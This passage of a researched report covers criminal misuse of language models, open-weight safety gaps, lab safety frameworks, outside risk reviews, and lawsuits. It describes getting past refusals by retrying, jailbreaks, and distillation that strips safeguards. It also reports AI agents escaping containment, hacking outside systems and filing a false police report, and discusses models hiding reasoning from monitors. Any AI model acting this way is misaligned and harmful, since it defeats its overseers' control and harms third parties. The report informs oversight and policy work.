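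The services also depended on the companies whose rules they broke, and three stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024. By March, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained were still available. One of the four was FreedomGPT, the service built on Llama 2, a model that Meta could not have switched off in this way.

No comparable study of the market seems to have appeared since, and the models in this one are now badly out of date. Anthropic's 2026 evidence suggests that criminals now trade heavily in access to mainstream models, and that anyone can download software that directs such a model through an attack. Chatbots marketed to criminals have less to offer when resellers can supply much better models. Some specialised services have still appeared, including a 2025 Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for scammers.

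### What a provider gives up by releasing weights

A company that releases a model's weights loses most of the safeguards that depend on hosting the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. The company can still publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

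The developer loses less control over people who lack the hardware to run a large model and rent a hosting service instead. It may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can often undo it with further training, and some models have little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China), refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers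 got past this by trying a few more times.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 proved vulnerable to hundreds of universal jailbreaks when Far.ai, another nonprofit, tested them, according to The Next Web. But xAI and Google can fix a jailbreak for all their users at once.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates in 2026 put the best open-weight models between four and ten months behind the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

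Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's findings, including estimates for hacking and for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
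| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably more reliable. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap in hacking widened between July and October.

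Someone with only a home computer has to use a smaller model, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

For most fraud, a delay of this length hardly matters. The phishing experiment in Braunschweig used small open-weight models, and their personalised emails still had about 1.8 times the click rate of generic ones. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla, 2026) tested eight open-weight models without any outside filter. The models often wrote phishing material in response to requests they could identify as phishing. For phone scams, the rate at which they produced usable text reached 98.5%, though this doesn't measure whether the text would fool anyone.

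The invented scam from earlier in the report shows why a slightly worse model may be good enough. With personalised messages and automated conversation, the scammer received 15 payments and made a profit of $11,200. Suppose a ban forces him to use a downloaded model that persuades a fifth fewer people but costs 5 cents per conversation instead of 20. He then receives 12 payments and makes $8,425, a quarter less than before but still far more than the $500 he could make without any model.

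A few months' delay matters more in hacking, where a stronger model may break into a system that a weaker one cannot. But the weaker model's lower price can make up for some failed attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on advertised prices.

### The debate over marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the harm already possible with closed models or older technology such as web search. This applies the idea of uplift to the decision to release a model. The researchers reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and hacking, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk.

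They proposed a six-step assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The table below applies the steps to a romance scam that uses a downloaded model.

| Step | Example: a romance scam |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | An organised group has the model talk to thousands of people |
| Assess the existing risk | Such groups already use forced workers and ChatGPT |
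| Assess existing defences | AI providers and dating platforms ban accounts, and banks block some payments |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | The group avoids bans by AI providers, but nobody has measured how much more it earns |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Dating platforms and banks can still act, whichever model wrote the messages |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Providers cannot observe downloaded models, so the number of such scams is unknown |

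By this reasoning, the marginal risk is probably small when a group only wants translations that ChatGPT would provide anyway. It is larger for an operation like the dating network, which a provider eventually found and banned.

Open-weight models have benefits beyond allowing outside study and spreading power over the technology, and decisions about release have to take these into account. According to Kapoor and colleagues, open weights let more people decide how a model should behave and make it easier to adapt models to other languages. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a provider. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, which is difficult when a company retires a closed model. But some benefits require more than the weights. For instance, researchers also need a model's training data to find out where its biases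 come from.

Criminals' behavior since 2024 gives some support to the view that the marginal risk of open-weight models is low. Many criminals go to considerable trouble to use closed models, through false identities, resellers and stolen keys, when they could download an open-weight model for free. They presumably find the closed models better or more convenient. But most of this evidence comes from companies that provide closed models, and they cannot see the criminals who download a model instead.

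The evidence of hacking risk has grown stronger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker could do the same by running the model on private computers, where no provider could notice.

Resellers may also help open-weight models catch up. Some record their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI companies, which use them to train their own models to imitate Claude, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges barely covered those subjects. Claude's safeguards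 do not carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the risk it describes is plausible.

Defenders can also use open-weight models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. AISI sees the delay before open-weight models catch up as a chance for organisations to strengthen their defences, but it estimated in July that they have only four to seven months.

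## What laboratories committed to safety research and what they delivered

Every safeguard described so far takes people, computing power and money. Laboratories have published a great deal about how they test and protect their models, but they seldom commit a fixed amount of any of these resources to safety. OpenAI made such a commitment to a new team in July 2023 and dissolved the team less than a year later.

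### Outside testing of GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it also published a system card, a document on the model's risks and how the company tested for them. The card describes red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for this work, in subjects such as disinformation, chemistry and computer security. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI used their findings to retrain GPT-4 before the launch.

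Fifty people at these rates would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000. Altman later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the experts' fees were at most about 0.2% of that. The fees do not include the work of OpenAI's own staff, who, according to the company, spent six months making the model safer. OpenAI did not say how much that work cost.

The tests covered everyday misuse as well as catastrophic risks. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, although its invented facts made it less useful where reliability mattered. On weapons, the main worry was that GPT-4 could shorten non-experts' research by finding obscure public information and explaining it to them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) notes that this part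 of the card gives few specific examples. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher responsible for it, said she wanted to inform well-meaning readers without helping malicious ones. That aim is reasonable, but without more detail outsiders cannot judge how good the tests were.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. But Europol could still get it to answer by disguising the requests, so OpenAI had not blocked simple ways around a refusal.

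### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". OpenAI's stated reason for the project was the danger that such a system might escape human control, not fraud or propaganda.

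The team never received that much, according to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work (Fortune, 2024). Leike said something similar publicly when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

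The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year after that, OpenAI could have kept the promise in full while devoting only 2.5% of its computing power to this research by mid-2026.

In December 2023, the team published an experiment in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more intelligent than themselves. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the model that supervised it. That month OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the same problem. OpenAI continued alignment research after the team ended, but outsiders no longer had a single group whose size and resources they could follow.

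### Three frameworks for severe risks

Laboratories have promised procedures more often than resources. In a frontier safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the tests and safeguards it will apply as its models approach that threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with such a framework. The best known are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

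Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

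Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports, and rules for external review of those reports. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic always decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, so the old promise never firmly bound the company. But outsiders could have accused Anthropic of breaking it, and a duty to publish reports is much easier to fulfil.

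OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger, including persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops persuasion and tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up their own development. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with manipulation through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people use its models.

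Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, where it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This is a smaller retreat than the labels suggest, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while under the new version OpenAI rates the model's abilities and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It is harder to defend the other change, which allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep better protections than the rival, but one careless competitor could still lower the standard for everyone.

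Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added Safeguards Reports, in which staff explain how they designed and tested a model's protections. According to OpenAI's announcement, an internal safety group reviews these reports and advises the leadership. The leadership makes the final decision. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

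Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has since revised it three times. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation and risks from misaligned models. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), introduced earlier warning levels that trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the company also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

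| Company and version | Main harms covered | Added | Dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Misaligned models, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons | Regular risk reports with outside review | Promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Safeguards Reports | Persuasion, and a limit that did not depend on rivals |
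| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Earlier warning levels and stronger security | Pledge to pause, according to critics |

The critics include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its regular assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), concludes that these three companies and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach a danger threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option of a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

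### Why fraud falls outside the frameworks

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Total losses reported to the FBI in 2025, including those that didn't involve AI, were far below the economic threshold. Only the Federal Trade Commission's highest estimate of what American consumers lose to fraud in a year comes close to it.

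Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also deal with severe or catastrophic harm. The dating-app network that ran mostly on Claude broke Anthropic's rules for users, but it would not have crossed any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies handle ordinary fraud through usage policies and the teams that find and ban accounts. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework while scammers use its models every day, and it does not need a framework to run an excellent abuse team.

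Commitments on disinformation are less clear-cut. OpenAI had removed the subject from its Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk levels for harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. The document was written to show how OpenAI's practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that went further than the law. Google DeepMind also covers manipulation, but only where a model could cause harm on a large scale. The abuse team still handles small cases, such as the propagandist whose tweet had 57 views.

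In hacking, the severe risks defined in the frameworks overlap with everyday crime. A model that can break into a well-defended company without help is a severe risk under any of these definitions, and it needs stronger versions of the abilities that the extortionist with 17 victims was already using. Research on testing and restricting those abilities can help reduce both severe risks and everyday crime.

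### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause mainly with the risk reports, so their quality matters a great deal. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

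Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and as a result rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons less favourably. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But it has made more commitments on these weapons than on any other subject, and the failure suggests that a safeguard that a company has promised can be missing for most of a year.

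On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

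If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reassurance will not last as they improve. Claude models had already gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three small-scale incidents during Anthropic's own tests, which the company reported on 30 July. An error in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way into bad decisions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

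For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut what they wrote, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, published on 5 November, but could share less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and remained free to state its main conclusions about risk. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's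 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition of its comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas against fixed standards. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

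| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The reviewers judged the companies' efforts on "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, "entirely inadequate". Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, Meta improved, four did worse and three kept their grade. The institute had added two headings and one reviewer since then, so small changes in grade mean little.

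The ranking is more useful than the grades. The reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and the institute could not check what companies claimed. A company that does good work in private scores badly, and one that publishes a lot may score better than it deserves. The institute also has a stake in some of the headings. One covers whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another covers whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised.

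Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. Google DeepMind said it had fully put its safety framework into practice. Anthropic and Meta said they had "substantially" done so. Both were asked what was still missing, but neither named anything in its printed answers. OpenAI said its implementation was in progress, and Z.ai had no published framework to implement.

OpenAI also used the survey to describe what it had delivered. Since December 2025 it has run an alignment research blog, which includes work on training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour and on finding unknown kinds of misalignment in everyday use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI had urged the whole industry not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, because doing so may teach a model to hide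 those signs. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally done this to a limited extent with some released models. It corrected the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### How Anthropic answers its critics

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, which drew the most detailed reply from a company's leader. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin cited the abandoned promise to pause, heavy spending on automating AI research and computing deals worth $500 billion. He also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker "compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules for models used only internally.

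Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with his own list, which included strict biological safeguards that annoyed customers, the delayed release of Mythos, support for a California safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He wrote that these costly decisions "far outweigh" the ones on Calvin's list. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, treated the computing deals as ordinary business and accepted that the company could have handled some other matters better. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if its models are among the best.

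Mowshowitz accepted that these measures had cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought other considerations had forced it to take several of them. The two lists are hard to compare. A delayed release shows that a company will give up revenue for safety, but it does not show how much research the company did in the meantime. Under Amodei's argument, spending on more capable models is also part of the safety strategy, so a falling share of spending on safety research would not count as a failure.

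### What can be counted

None of the Index's 37 headings covers the number of safety staff or the share of money or computing power that goes to safety. No leading laboratory seems to publish audited figures for these, and the available figures are scattered and mostly old. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left. The same month, Google DeepMind's main alignment and safety team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, almost doubling since the start of 2023.

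Departures from safety teams get more attention than hiring. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on safety researchers who publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. Such resignations can show what well-informed people think of their employers, but a team can lose prominent members and still grow.

Grants are easier to follow. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, in July 2023. That October, the Forum announced a fund for independent safety research with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists, about a tenth of the cost of training GPT-4. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Its main areas include health and AI resilience, which covers independent testing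 and basic safety research, but the Foundation did not specify how much would go to each. Amodei's list also includes a 5% contribution of stock to a public benefit fund, whose purposes may be much wider than safety.

An increase from $10 million to $1 billion would be impressive even if only part of the money reaches safety researchers. But spending on more capable models has also grown enormously. Calvin's figure for Anthropic's computing deals is 500 times the Foundation's $1 billion. The comparison is crude, because the deals belong to a different company, probably run for many years, and will also supply some computing power for safety research.

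Whether safety effort is growing depends on which of two measures one uses. If S is spending on safety and C is all other spending on AI, then

safety's share = S / (S + C)

Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on safety and $950 million on everything else, which makes safety's share 5%. If its safety spending triples to $150 million while the rest grows tenfold to $9.5 billion, the share falls to 1.6%. The laboratory would be right to say that it had tripled its investment in safety, and so would a critic who said that safety's share had fallen by about two thirds.

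Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that the yearly number of AI safety papers grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, but these papers made up only about 2% of AI research. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that period, so the figures don't cover what happened afterwards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar pattern in more recent years, with more safety benchmarks, company policies and government institutes, but concludes that work on responsible AI, which also includes privacy and data protection, is not keeping pace with deployment.

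The right measure of safety research depends on the problem. Once a company develops a method for testing biological knowledge, it can use that method on many models, so the absolute amount of research matters most. Reviewing suspicious accounts takes more work as the number of users rises, so a team that grows more slowly than the user base will fall behind. Alignment may be the hardest case, because each more capable model can fail in ways the previous one could not.

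Even complete accounts would not show how much effort a laboratory puts into safety. Training a chatbot on human rankings of its answers makes it refuse to write malware and also makes it more pleasant to use, so a company could book the cost under safety or product development. Spending can also fall because the work has improved. Anthropic's second set of weapons classifiers refuses fewer harmless requests than the first and needs less than a tenth of the computing power, which would look like a cut in safety effort if computing power were the only measure.

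## Whether misuse caused the growth in safety work

Since 2022, more people have used language models, more criminals have misused them, and laboratories have done more safety work. One explanation is that mass adoption increased misuse, which led laboratories to invest more in alignment and security. If that is right, laboratories would have done less safety work if they had had the same models and as many users but hardly any misuse.

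Nobody can observe how safety work would have developed without the misuse. But other explanations for the growth in safety work predict different kinds of work at different times, so the order of events and the laboratories' stated reasons are useful evidence.

### Misuse before and after mass adoption

The evidence that adoption led to misuse is fairly strong. By April 2025, models were writing about half of the spam in Barracuda's collection, and all 34 scam insiders interviewed about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work. The added harm to victims is much less certain, but a provider can respond to abuse on its own servers without knowing what victims lost.

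OpenAI was already finding and stopping misuse of its language models almost nine months before it released ChatGPT. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, it wrote that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. It had worried most about disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies.

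### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When safety work should grow | Work that should grow most |
|---|---|---|
| Observed abuse | After providers discover new abuse | Account bans, fraud detection and filters for common crimes |
| Regulation and liability | Before summits, legal deadlines and trials | Published policies, audits and incident reports |
| Business customers' demands | As sales to companies grow | Data protection, security and fewer false refusals |
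| Growing model abilities | As models approach dangerous abilities | Safeguards against weapons and hacking, and protection of weights |
| Older concern about misaligned AI | Before ChatGPT, whatever criminals do | Alignment research |

These explanations can all be partly true. Misuse can also contribute indirectly through the others, for example when a government passes a law because of a wave of fraud. A company whose revenue grows tenfold can afford to enlarge every team, including its safety teams.

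Observed abuse clearly explains the work of the teams that investigate and ban accounts. Anthropic's investigators turn what they learn from each case into new automated checks, and without the abuse they would have had no cases to learn from.

Past misuse explains the most advanced safeguards less well. Anthropic has put years of work into classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although none of the biology cases it has published involved an attack. Romance scams are common, yet widely used moderation tools missed them in tests. The weapons classifiers are meant for misuse that a more capable model might make possible, so the growth in models' abilities explains them better.

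### Safety work that began before ChatGPT

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risks to 2016. In 2017, he and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of training from human feedback, which they tested on video games and simulated robots. He and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research in January 2022. All of this happened before ChatGPT was released, so misuse of ChatGPT can't have started it, although it may have sped up what followed.

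Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were concerned early on about misuse as well as misalignment, and they expected misuse before they saw much of it. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of spam and propaganda. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding plan as developing both methods for shaping a model's behaviour and safeguards against misuse.

On 22 March 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories raised concerns about propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. Of these, only propaganda clearly concerned misuse.

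On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. The statement does not mention fraud, hacking or propaganda.

The March letter came out four months after ChatGPT but only eight days after GPT-4, so its timing fits alarm about new abilities at least as well as alarm about abuse. ChatGPT's popularity probably mattered in another way, by making the public and governments pay attention. The laboratories did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

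### Summits, institutes and laws

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and test models before release, including for biological and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team 16 days earlier, for reasons unrelated to fraud.

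The British government held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that listed intentional misuse and problems of control as risks. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and set up a criminal misuse team there, run jointly with the ministry responsible for policing. Criminal misuse thus had some influence on what governments studied.

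The summits seem to have influenced when companies published their plans. OpenAI announced its preparedness team on 26 October 2023, less than a week before Bletchley. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework a few days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to produce such frameworks. But Anthropic's first policy came out before either meeting, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been working on their plans for months. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* now lists the company's tests for deception and jailbreaking under its Seoul promises, but the company might have run those tests anyway.

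Some of these duties are now law. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had backed this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois because nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write more specific rules.

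California's law addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it has little to do with ordinary fraud. Theft by deception can qualify if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, but thousands of separate romance scams would not.

The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with that much revenue every quarter.

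The American government still relies mostly on promises. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took the terms to mean that the companies would press ahead and police themselves. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

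Regulation is a good explanation for published frameworks and incident reports but a weaker one for research, because none of these laws specifies how much alignment research a laboratory must do.

### Lawsuits and the cost of harm

Liability can make a company pay for safety even if no law requires a particular safeguard. But it works only if victims can trace their losses to the company. The yearly saving from a safeguard is roughly

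saving = total harm × share traced to the company × share the safeguard prevents

Suppose scammers who use a provider's model steal $1 billion a year, and victims can trace 0.1% of this to the model. A filter that halved the fraud would save victims $500 million but would save the provider only $500,000 in compensation, even if courts made it repay all the traced losses. When a laboratory's own agent breaks into another company, the evidence linking the harm to the laboratory is much better, so liability should encourage work on containing agents more than work on preventing fraud.

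The lawsuits of 2026 fit this prediction. On 12 November, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI found out only days later. They also list cases in which models tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

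The plaintiffs object to five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026): AI systems that improve themselves, the development of AI at least as capable as people, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack outside computers or can escape control. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to stop the development and release of more capable systems, and to stop AI from directing research into such systems on its own. Misuse does appear in the case, since Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, but none of the five practices is ordinary fraud or propaganda.

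The suit came too late to explain any safety work before November 2026, and no court had ruled on it when Bot Mutiny wrote. It could also discourage other executives from speaking about AI's dangers, because the plaintiffs use executives' own warnings as evidence, including Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world".

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI may already have changed what a laboratory does. The state sued in June, accusing the company of deceptive marketing, creating a public nuisance and breaching its duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September it asked a court to bar OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters. But Fortune reported on 26 September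 that OpenAI was pausing because its agents had escaped again the previous weekend. The pause is therefore not strong evidence for the effect of liability, since either the court request or the escape could have led to it. Neither event involved a criminal using ChatGPT.

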